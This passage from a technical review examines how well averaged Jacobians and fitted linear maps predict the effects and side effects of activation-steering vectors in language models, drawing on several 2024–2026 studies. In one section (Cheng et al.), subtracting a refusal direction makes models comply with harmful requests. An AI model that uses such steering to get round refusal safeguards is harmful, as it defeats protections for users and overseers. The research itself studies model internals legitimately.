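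Checking whether the target word ranks first is a fairly lenient test. The predicted rise for the target is proportional to $\|v_s\|$, and for another word $t$ it is proportional to $\|v_t\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two J-lens vectors. The target should rank first unless another word's vector is much longer or nearly parallel to the target's. A prediction could therefore have large errors in the size of the rise and still correctly rank the target first.

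The effects on the other words are more informative. To first order, steering towards $s$ changes the score of $t$ by

$$\Delta z_{st} \approx \frac{r}{\sigma}\, v_t^\top \hat v_s$$

where $\sigma$ is a typical value of the scale in the final normalisation. Murphy and Brostow compared the predicted and measured effects with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The mean over the 19 models was 0.70. With shuffled words it was between 0.01 and 0.04. A correlation of 0.70 means that the predicted ranks account for about half of the variance in the measured ranks ($0.70^2 = 0.49$).

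The shuffled control rules out chance, but not the possibility that word similarity alone explains the result. Related words lie close together in most representations of language, so an ordinary table of word similarities might also predict that a push towards *dog* helps *puppy* more than *carburetor*. The identity map, whose prediction for the same intervention is proportional to $u_t^\top \hat v_s$, would be a better control, but Murphy and Brostow's within-model test doesn't include it.

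A different experiment does compare the averaged map with the identity. It fits a linear map that carries steering vectors from one model into another, then tests whether a carried vector has the same side effects as the receiving model's own vector for the same word. At 53% depth, the correlation was 0.85 for J-lens vectors and 0.68 for plain readout vectors, which are what J-lens vectors become when the identity replaces the averaged map. At 20–33% depth, in a smaller set of models, it was 0.85–0.86 for J-lens vectors and 0.44–0.48 for readout vectors. The averaged map clearly adds something in early layers. But this experiment measures agreement between two models, which could agree closely on side effects that the first-order formula predicts badly.

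### What double-centring and ranking leave out

The measured quantity is a change in log-probability, which differs from the change in a score:

$$\Delta \log p_{st} = \Delta z_{st} - \Delta \log Z_s$$

$Z_s$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. When steering raises one word strongly, $Z_s$ grows and every log-probability falls by the same amount. This drop depends on the steering vector but not on the candidate word. To remove it, Murphy and Brostow arrange the shifts in a table with one row per steering vector and one column per candidate, and subtract each row's mean. They also subtract each column's mean, which removes a word's general tendency to rise or fall whatever the vector. Both steps subtract the overall mean, so they add it back once. With $R_s$, $C_t$ and $G$ for the row, column and overall means, the double-centred shift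 is

$$\Delta \log p_{st} - R_s - C_t + G$$

Suppose that two vectors and two candidates give these shifts:

| Steering towards | Shift of *puppy* | Shift of *Paris* | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | +2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| *France* | −2 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Column mean | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

*Paris* falls by 3 under both vectors. After double-centring, its value is $-3 + 0.5 + 3 - 1.5 = -1$ for the *dog* vector and $-3 + 2.5 + 3 - 1.5 = +1$ for the *France* vector. The positive value means that *Paris* fell less under the *France* vector than the general fall in that row and column would predict, not that it became more likely.

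A correlation of 0.70 on these values therefore shows that the map often predicts which words a vector favours relative to others. It doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, because a rank correlation stays the same if every prediction is ten times too large. It also doesn't test whether a word's probability rises or falls. Each pair of words has one value pooled over the 16 prompts, so large errors on a single prompt may not show up in the correlation.

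In their transfer experiment, Murphy and Brostow found that steering with a model's own J-lens vectors at 87% depth raised the target's log-probability by 17.3 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 30 million. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so as the vector gets longer, this effect must eventually level off, while the linear prediction for the score keeps growing.

### The vectors come from the map they test

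The main objection to this test is that the averaged map determines both the steering vectors and the predictions. Each steering vector is $\bar J^\top u_s$, and the prediction for another word is the inner product of two such vectors.

The measured effects come from running the whole nonlinear network, so the test isn't circular. The forecast could have failed, and in Qwen3-8B it partly did. But J-lens vectors favour the directions that the averaged map amplifies most, so their context coherence is probably higher than that of vectors from other sources.

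A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Take a steering vector of length 1 in which a part of length 0.25 acts the same way on every prompt and has its effect multiplied by 4. The other part has length 0.97. Its effect is multiplied by only 2, but it points in unrelated directions on different prompts and averages to zero. The shared effect has size $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ and the prompt-specific effect has size $0.97 \times 2 = 1.94$. The averaged map explains a share of

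$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 1.94^2} \approx 0.21$$

of the squared response. For the first part alone, it would explain everything. A test restricted to J-lens vectors resembles a test of the first part alone, while an experimenter who steers with a difference of activations adds both parts.

### Splitting a difference of activations in two

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is closer to the ordinary case. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without using the averaged map. They recorded the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts.

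They then split each concept vector into the best approximation they could find as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the remainder. The J-lens part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, which corresponds to about a quarter of its length.

To compare the parts, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it in one word. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen item for another. With J-lens vectors, the swap first finds the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_t$ of the old and new items in the current state, and then exchanges them. The change to the state is

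$$(c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

A swap thus steers along the fixed direction $v_t - v_s$, with a strength that depends on the prompt. Because the strength varies, the proof that the averaged map is exact on average doesn't strictly apply to swaps.

Gurnee and colleagues counted a swap as successful if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. They chose new items from outside the model's original top ten answers and made all the interventions the same size.

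| Vectors used for the swap | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two items | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The averaged map would predict the weak effect of the remainder. In an exact fit with non-negative weights, the remainder is perpendicular to every J-lens vector with a positive weight. If the item's own J-lens vector is one of the 16, the inner product that gives the item's predicted rise is therefore zero, or close to zero in practice because the fitting method is approximate. In this sense, the experiment supports the map for vectors that the map did not produce.

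The remainder could still work indirectly if later layers detect the concept in it and then write the concept along the J-lens directions. To check this, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at the values they have without intervention, at every position and layer, and left the rest of the state free to change. The remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero, so even its small effect had passed through the J-lens directions.

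A second task gave similar results. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. The model named the concept nearly as often when they injected the J-lens part of a concept vector as when they injected the J-lens vector. It rarely named the concept when they injected the remainder, even at several times the strength, and under the clamp the remainder had almost no effect.

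These results are a limited test of prediction. Giving every intervention the same size makes the J-lens part about four times as long as it is in the original concept vector, so the 59% doesn't show how well the whole vector would do. The measure is also coarse because it records only whether an answer enters the top five. The main limit is that both tasks require the model to name a concept, which is the effect J-lens vectors are built to capture. The same researchers found that the model can still write fluently and parse its input when they suppress its J-lens content, so a vector for tone or formatting could act largely through the remainder.

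The averaged map also can't predict when an injected vector's effect will appear, because it gives one value for all later positions. In the injection experiment, the researchers injected the *lightning* vector throughout the user's message, and the model named lightning at the point in its reply where it reported the thought, but not earlier.

### Forecasting side effects with a fitted matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used standard difference-of-means vectors and tried to predict their side effects before steering. They did not compute Jacobians. They fitted a matrix $W$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large entries, to predict the state at a later layer from the state at the injection layer on ordinary, unsteered text. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

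$$r_j^\top W v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector and $r_j$ is a linear probe, a direction trained to detect behaviour $j$ in the later state. The formula has the same form as $u^\top \bar J v$, but a fitted matrix replaces the averaged map $\bar J$ and the probe replaces the token's readout $u$.

The researchers tested 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, refusal and empathy, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every output for all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 generations per model, while the forecast needed at most 2,039 unsteered ones. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect.

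Ong and colleagues point out that steering side effects are often asymmetric, whereas the cosine between two steering vectors, which many people use to estimate them, is the same in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. A forecast that carries one vector forward and measures the result against a different one can capture this asymmetry.

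The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors whose effects the researchers had held out. It covers the behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe applied to the vector itself (identity map) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
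| Probe applied to the vector after the fitted matrix | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the measured change in the state | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The fitted matrix does modestly better than the identity in all three models. On the full set of 67 behaviours, however, the identity was slightly ahead in Gemma-3-12B. The fourth row uses the real change in the state, so it contains no error from the matrix, but it is clearly better in only one model. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the probes. When the researchers retrained the readout directions on steered data, the measured changes gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.70.

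So a single matrix can carry difference-of-means vectors forward with little loss that these probes can detect. Two things weaken this result as evidence for the averaged Jacobian. The later layer was only four or five layers past the injection, and even the identity does fairly well over such a short span. Also, a matrix fit by regression can differ from the averaged Jacobian when activations are not Gaussian.

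The forecasts were also poor at picking out the largest effects. Of the five behaviours that the fitted matrix ranked highest for a vector, 25–34% were among the top tenth of measured effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they had responded to other steering vectors gave 42–54%, though this requires steering data. For its strongest predictions, the fitted matrix gave the correct sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 66–75% for the cosine, but the difference could be due to chance.

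### A steering vector that is itself a mean derivative

The studies so far take a vector and ask what it does. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use an averaged derivative to produce the vector. They start from LoRA adapters, small trained changes to a model's weights, each of which makes the model behave in a certain way. Let $s$ be the strength of an adapter, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Turning it on slightly changes the state at a layer by

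$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + s\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

The vector $g(x)$ approximates the adapter's effect on prompt $x$. It differs between prompts, while a steering vector has to be the same for all of them. The average of $g(x)$ is the constant vector with the smallest mean squared error, for the same reason that the averaged Jacobian is the best fixed matrix for first-order responses. But the derivative here is with respect to the adapter's strength, not the state at an earlier layer, so it gives the vector to add and doesn't predict how that vector will affect later layers.

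Kunda and colleagues bound the two errors in this approximation. The curvature error is at most proportional to $s^2$ and to the size of the second derivatives with respect to $s$. For the averaging error, they start from the fact that the mean squared distance from an average is half the mean squared distance between pairs. Suppose that no two activations in the dataset are more than $L$ apart, and that $g$ changes by at most $Q$ per unit of distance. Then no two values of $g$ differ by more than $QL$, and

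$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|g(x_m) - \bar g\|^2 \le \frac{Q^2L^2}{2}$$

The same argument would apply to the response $J_xv$ of a later layer, where $x$ denotes all the activations that affect the Jacobian. One fixed matrix works well if the Jacobian changes slowly and the prompts are similar. The bound assumes the worst case for both, so it could be far above the real error.

They also developed HeRD-Merging, a method for combining adapters that penalises curvature and any variation in $g$ between prompts. In the main comparison, they steered towards three styles (heavy analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination, and used classifiers to detect each style in the output. Adding a vector at one layer produced the requested style in 46.4% of cases on average with HeRD-Merging and 42.6% with plain adapters. The best of five other steering methods reached 30.3%,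 and difference-of-means vectors reached 27.4%.

The adapters themselves offer a more telling comparison, because they are what the derivative approximates. These are the results with HeRD-Merging:

| Model | Adapters at all layers | Mean-derivative vectors at all layers | Mean-derivative vector at one layer | Difference-of-means vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% | 24.5% |
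| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% | 26.2% |

The constant vectors recover most of the adapters' effect in Qwen, but only about half in Mistral and Gemma. Analogies account for much of the difference. In Mistral, the adapters produced analogies in 76.0% of cases and the vectors at all layers in 0.3%. In Gemma, the adapters produced them in 61.5% and the vectors in 0.3%. An analogy needs different content for every question, which a constant vector may be unable to supply, but that would not explain why the vectors reached 66.0% in Qwen. Because the comparison replaces full-strength adapters with constant vectors, it can't separate the averaging error from the curvature error.

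### A failed replication on GPT-2

Attempts to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, have failed. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the correct token thousands of places down, while the logit lens ranked it within the top few dozen. Estimating the map from five times as much text made almost no difference. The J-lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, where averaging over later positions should have helped it.

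The logit lens may have done better partly because it works unusually well on GPT-2. Another reason may be that the J-lens's map was estimated partly from the first few positions of a text, which in many transformers attract a great deal of attention and have abnormal activations. Leaving out the first 16 positions when estimating the map improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers of GPT-2 small from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out 32 improved it to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens.

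In GPT-2 medium, the strongest directions of the averaged map amplify their input about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream does. These directions favour punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the map reduces their relative weight. This improved the readings at every layer, and at layer 12 the corrected map slightly outperformed the logit lens, though on a small sample. The uncorrected map seems to give too little weight to information that passes through the layers unchanged.

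There is also a reason why a map could read states badly and still predict steering. A first-order approximation around a typical state $h_0$ has a constant term:

$$f(h) \approx \bar J h + \big(f(h_0) - \bar J h_0\big)$$

The J-lens keeps only $\bar J h$ and omits the constant term. Omitting a large constant distorts the ranking of tokens in the same way on every prompt. A steering experiment compares runs with and without the added vector, so the constant cancels. These GPT-2 tests involved no steering, and the smallest model in Murphy and Brostow's steering test was slightly larger than GPT-2 medium and from a different family. The failure is a reason for caution about using the averaged map on small models, but it doesn't contradict the steering results.

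### Comparisons still to be made

None of these experiments compares the averaged map's numerical predictions with the measured effects of a vector made from activation differences, or with predictions from each prompt's own Jacobian on the same steered prompts. They use the identity as a baseline only for Ong and colleagues' fitted matrix, for transfer between models, and for reading states.

Murphy and Brostow already have much of the data for the first comparison. To see whether model families share side effects, they steered 17 models towards 300 words and recorded the effects on about 2,200 other words. They used both J-lens vectors and activation-based vectors, each of which is a word's mean hidden state minus the general mean. The side effects of the activation-based vectors correlated more strongly between families (0.62–0.68) than those of the J-lens vectors (0.44–0.51), so they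 are systematic enough to be worth predicting. If $a_s$ is the activation-based vector for word $s$, the averaged map's prediction for word $t$ is proportional to $v_t^\top a_s$, and the identity map's is proportional to $u_t^\top a_s$. The only remaining step is to correlate each prediction with the measured shifts.

The comparison with a prompt's own Jacobian needs new runs, but they would take little compute. Computing $J_xa$ takes one derivative in the direction of $a$, which uses about as much compute as a few ordinary runs of the model and doesn't require the full matrix. On each prompt, the difference between $J_xa$ and $\bar Ja$ would give the averaging error, and the difference between $J_xa$ and the measured change, scaled for the strength used, would give the curvature error.

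## How attention and gates change a vector's path from prompt to prompt

A transformer's weights are the same for every prompt, so its local Jacobian can vary only through quantities the network computes from the text. In each block, these are the attention weights, the feed-forward gates and the length of the current state.

### Where one block's derivative depends on the prompt

Both halves of a block normalise the state before using it. Most current models divide the state $h$ by its root-mean-square size $r(h)$ and multiply the result by learned weights. Leaving those weights aside, the derivative is

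$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\frac{h}{r(h)} = \frac{1}{r(h)}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right)$$

Doubling the state's length halves the effect of the same added vector. The bracket removes the part of the vector that points along the current state, because normalisation cancels any change in length.

Attention comes next. At position $t'$, an attention head gives weights $a_{t't}$ to its own position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is $o_{t'} = \sum_t a_{t't}\,W n_t$. Here $n_t$ is the normalised state at position $t$, and $W$ is a fixed matrix, the product of the head's value and output matrices. Suppose that a vector added at one earlier position $t$ changes $n_t$ by $\varepsilon$. To first order, the output changes by

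$$\Delta o_{t'} \approx a_{t't}\,W\varepsilon \;+\; a_{t't}\,(W n_t - o_{t'})\,\Delta s_{t't}$$

where $\Delta s_{t't}$ is the change in the attention score, the number that determines the weight.

In the first term, the fixed matrix $W$ transforms the vector and the attention weight scales the result. If the head gives position $t$ a weight of 0.6 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, the transformed vector is thirty times as large on the first. A layer has many heads, each with its own matrix, so changes in their weights between prompts also change the direction of their combined output.

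The second term comes from the vector's effect on the weights themselves. Its direction is $W n_t - o_{t'}$, which depends on the text and not on the added vector. The vector only determines how much more or less of that content the head picks up. (At $t'=t$, the vector also changes the position's query, and with it the scores of all the positions it can attend to.)

The feed-forward network in many models contains gated units. Such a unit computes two numbers from its input $x$ and multiplies one by a function of the other:

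$$\mathrm{Swish}(w^\top x)\,\cdot\, z^\top x, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = g\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(g)$$

Adding $\varepsilon$ to the input changes the second factor by $z^\top\varepsilon$. The gate multiplies this change by about 5 when $w^\top x = 5$, but by about $-0.03$ when $w^\top x = -5$. Adding $\varepsilon$ also changes the gate's value, which adds a term proportional to $z^\top x$.

Much of the dependence on attention disappears if an experimenter adds the vector at every position. The first term then becomes a sum over positions, and because the weights add up to 1, the result is $W\varepsilon$ wherever the head attends. Differences in length between positions change only the size of this result. Adding the same vector to every key would also raise all scores equally, leaving the weights unchanged, although this second cancellation is only partial in models that rotate keys according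 to their position. A steering vector added throughout a prompt is therefore easier to predict than a feature that appears at a single token.

### An exact linear account of one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that these prompt-dependent quantities are all that prevents the network from being linear. He runs the model on one input $x^*$ and treats three things as constants: the divisor in each normalisation, the Swish factor in each gate, and the attention weights. The rest of the network is a chain of matrix products. Differentiating it gives one matrix $J_i^+$ per input token, which he calls the detached Jacobian, and the output is

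$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

where $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$. No constant term is necessary because the linear layers in these models have no biases.

Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. The reconstruction error was about one millionth of the output's spread at 32-bit precision and about one thousandth at 16-bit. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings did not reproduce the output.

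The matrices apply only to the sequence that produced them. Golden had Llama 3.2 3B generate three tokens, "The 201", from only the beginning-of-text token. The matrix for that same beginning-of-text token was different at each step. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to possible next words such as *most*, and the leading input directions corresponded to words in the prompt such as *bridge* and *Marin*.

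A linear map that reproduces the output exactly with its gates frozen can still mispredict the effect of an added vector. For example, a gated unit that multiplies its input by itself computes $f(x) = x\cdot x$. At $x=3$ the frozen gate is 3, and $3\times3$ gives the correct output, 9. If the input rises to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61, but the frozen unit predicts 0.3 because its gate stays at 3. The true derivative, 6, predicts 0.6. At $x=1$ the frozen gate is 1, so the linear map is different, though it again gives the exact output. Golden acknowledges that the reconstruction fails even close to the original input. The averaged map uses ordinary derivatives, which include changes in gates and attention weights, so averaging detached Jacobians, which hold these fixed, would give a different matrix.

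### Refusal steering with the attention weights held fixed

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied whether steering changes attention weights much. They steered refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They took the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions and added or subtracted it at every token position. In tests on 100 prompts of each kind, adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

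The experimenters then blocked one path at a time. To hold the attention weights fixed, for example, they stored the weights from an unsteered run and used them in the steered run, repeating this for each generated token. The table shows by how many percentage points blocking each path reduced the change in refusal.

| Blocked path | Average loss | Range over models and prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
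| Changes in the attention weights | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| All changes in the values that attention carries | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to those values | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward networks | 45.2 | 23–76 |

Steering worked almost as well with the unsteered attention weights, so for this vector the term in $\Delta s$ matters little, and most of attention's contribution comes from the heads' fixed matrices.

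Cheng and colleagues also derive the direct contribution exactly, for a vector $s$ of any length. In each head, the contribution is $W$ applied to $s$ (after the normalisation's learned scaling), times a positive number that depends on the prompt. Its direction is the same for every input, as the argument about weights that add up to 1 implies, so one fixed matrix per head could predict it. But the positive numbers differ between heads and prompts, so the direction of several heads' combined contribution can change from prompt to prompt.

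The path also seems to depend little on how the experimenters obtained the vector. About 10% of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. Two vectors trained by other methods had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with the others, but the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90% or more.

This evidence supports a single averaged map, but it has two limits. The experiment froze the weights at each prompt's own values, so it shows that steering doesn't change them much, but not that they are similar across prompts, which would matter for a vector added at one position. It also covers only refusal, which Cheng and colleagues chose partly because steering works so well on it.

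### Comparing Jacobians across tokens and prompts

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared the Jacobians of single blocks in 38 language models, leaving out the direct residual path. They measured how nearly the singular vectors of one Jacobian diagonalise another, which would be exact if both matrices amplified the same input directions into the same output directions. The leading singular vectors agreed strongly from token to token for a token's effect on its own position, but less consistently for effects between different positions. Untrained networks showed neither kind of agreement, so training produces it.

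The comparison across prompts comes from Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians of the block, all from the final token to itself. They scored each pair by

$$\mathrm{sim}_m(J_1,J_2) = \frac{\|(U_1\Sigma_1)^\top U_2\Sigma_2\|_*}{\|\Sigma_1\|_F\,\|\Sigma_2\|_F}$$

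The columns of $U$ are the $m$ output directions that a Jacobian amplifies most, $\Sigma$ holds their singular values, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The score is 1 when the two sets of output directions match in direction and relative strength, and 0 when they are perpendicular.

For unrelated prompts, the alignment score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers, where people often add steering vectors. For prompts about clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Both scores were well above the random-matrix baseline. Skifstad and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3-8B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

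The score also leaves out two differences that affect an averaged map. It doesn't compare input directions, so a Jacobian that responds only to $(1,0)$ and another that responds only to $(0,1)$ score 1 if both write to the same output direction. It doesn't compare signs either, so a Jacobian $J$ and its negative $-J$ score 1 even though their average is zero. High similarity therefore doesn't imply high context coherence. The comparison also excludes attention from other positions, where Aubry and colleagues found less consistency, and it covers one block at a time, while a steering vector may pass through twenty.

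Yan and colleagues found that a few pairs of positions carry most of the Jacobian's squared size. They also tried to separate nearby pairs from the rest. When they kept only the nearby pairs, or removed them, the lens's ability to predict the next tokens and to read out concepts rose and fell together, so the separation did not give two cleanly different maps.

### Steering with one Jacobian per layer

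Skifstad and colleagues put the similarity to use in a controller. Standard activation addition uses a strength chosen in advance. Their method, A-LQR, instead measures the state at each layer and adjusts the added vector accordingly. It works on the final token only and has these steps:

1. At each layer $k$, take the difference between mean activations on wanted and unwanted text. Call its length $\mu_k$ and its unit direction $v_k$.
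2. Set a target $\lambda\mu_k$ for the component of the state along $v_k$, where $\lambda$ is a strength that the user chooses.
3. Compute the Jacobian of every block once, at the mean activations on wanted text.
4. Feed these Jacobians to the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. Working backwards from the last layer, it computes a matrix $K_k$ for each layer that balances missing the target against the size of the intervention.
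5. While the model runs, add $(\lambda\mu_k - v_k^\top h_k)\,K_k v_k$ to the state $h_k$.

The matrices $K_k$ stay the same for all prompts, so the method relies on one linear model of the network. That model differs from the averaged map because it uses the Jacobian at an average state instead of averaging the Jacobians at many states. For example, for $f(x)=x^3$ and the two states $-1$ and $1$, the derivative at the average state is 0, but the average derivative is 3.

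To see how errors build up, Skifstad and colleagues follow the distance $\delta_k$ between the steered state and a reference path through the layers. Let $A_k$ be the Jacobian on that path. They prove that

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\right)$$

The matrix $\Phi_{k,i}$ is the product of the corrected Jacobians $A_j-K_j$ from layer $i$ to layer $k-1$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ measures how far the reference path is from one the network would follow by itself, and $L_i$ bounds the curvature. Each layer adds an error that grows with the square of the current distance, and later layers shrink or enlarge that error. If the controller makes the products $\Phi$ small, errors from earlier layers fade.

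The researchers estimated $L_i$ as the largest value observed in sampled runs, then checked the bound on ten runs in which the controller pulled a random prompt's state towards another prompt's path. The bound held at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and tests on other models gave similar results. With harder pairs, such as a Japanese prompt and a reference path from program code, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable. These results are encouraging for feedback control but are weaker evidence about ordinary steering, where nothing measures or corrects the state after the single addition. $A_j$ then replaces $A_j-K_j$, and the errors may not shrink.

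Skifstad and colleagues also tested the controller's effect on the output. The controller's closest competitor, S-PID, uses the same targets and feedback but no Jacobians. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of toxic continuations for 1,000 prompts, averaged over five runs. The last three give a score for answers to misleading questions, which is the percentage that are truthful multiplied by the percentage that are informative.

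| Model | Toxic, unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR | Truthfulness score, unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 41.5 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
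| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A-LQR matched or beat S-PID on toxicity in every model, and on truthfulness in all but the smallest, where the two were about equal. S-PID's toxicity results for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B also came with badly degraded text. But steering Qwen-2.5-14B for truthfulness with A-LQR lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 71.7%.

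The advantage depends on the steering strength. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B produced toxic text 39.7% of the time without steering. At $\lambda=1$, S-PID reduced this to 2.7% and A-LQR to 13.2%. At $\lambda=2$, S-PID's output became incoherent, while A-LQR reduced the rate to 3.7% with far less repetition.

So fixed Jacobians seem to help a controller steer strongly without degrading the text. It is unclear how accurate they need to be, because feedback can correct for a crude model of the network. The comparison doesn't include the same controller with the identity matrix in place of the Jacobians, which would show how much they contribute.

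### How well the induced shifts agree

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct measurements of how a steering vector's effect varies between inputs. They used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It. They then added one vector at a time and recorded the shift $\Delta_x$ it caused at every later layer for input $x$. They measured agreement as the average cosine between $\Delta_x$ and the mean shift.

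If all shifts have the same length $L$ and their mean is $m$, this measure equals their context coherence:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\Delta_x, m)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_x]^\top m}{L\,\|m\|} = \frac{\|m\|}{L}$$

The square of this number is then the largest share of the squared shift that any fixed prediction could explain. The shifts come from vectors at full strength, so curvature and saturation also affect them.

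The next table is for the vector added at layer 0, the first layer of each model. The share is the square of the agreement, assuming equal lengths.

| Model | Measured at | Agreement | Largest share a fixed prediction could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | layer 1 | 0.96 | 92% |
| | layer 8 | 0.54 | 29% |
| | layer 25 | 0.31 | 10% |
| | layer 27 (last) | 0.57 | 32% |
| Llama3.1-8B-It | layer 1 | 0.84 | 71% |
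| | layer 5 | 0.38 | 14% |
| | layer 11 | 0.24 | 6% |
| | layer 31 (last) | 0.57 | 32% |

Agreement falls over the first several layers and recovers at the end, so the last layers convert quite different shifts into a more uniform effect on the output. An averaged map could therefore predict token scores better than it predicts the state at a middle layer. This is a problem for following features, because people want to track most of them through the middle of the network. Vectors added at later layers kept more of their agreement. For vectors added at layer 14 of Qwen, agreement was still 0.71 at the last layer.

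Sinii and colleagues also found that an early vector does not turn into the vector that training finds at a later layer. The shift produced by Qwen's layer-14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the trained vector at layer 15, 0.37 at layer 16 and 0.11 at layer 20. Yet steering at either layer 14 or layer 20 raised average accuracy by similar amounts, from 14.3% to 40.0% at layer 14 and to 36.6% at layer 20. Two vectors with the same purpose at different layers therefore need not be earlier and later forms of one direction, and a perfect map would show that these two differ.

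The average shifts at the last layer were more alike. Shifts from vectors added at earlier layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, but about 0.21 with the last layer's own vector. That vector works mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt recovered about three quarters of its benefit.

In Qwen's final block, adding the penultimate layer's vector to the queries or keys of any one head had little effect, but adding it to the values of a single head closed the gap between the full effect and the effect without attention. This result agrees with the refusal experiment. Qwen vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% accuracy, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalisation at the input of layer 25, since a vector inserted just after it largely recovered the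 performance.

### Prompts on which steering fails

Differences in the induced shift may be one reason steering works on some prompts and not others. Braun studied such failures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering that has a positive effect on average can still do nothing, or push the answer the wrong way, on individual questions, and for some behaviours this happens often.

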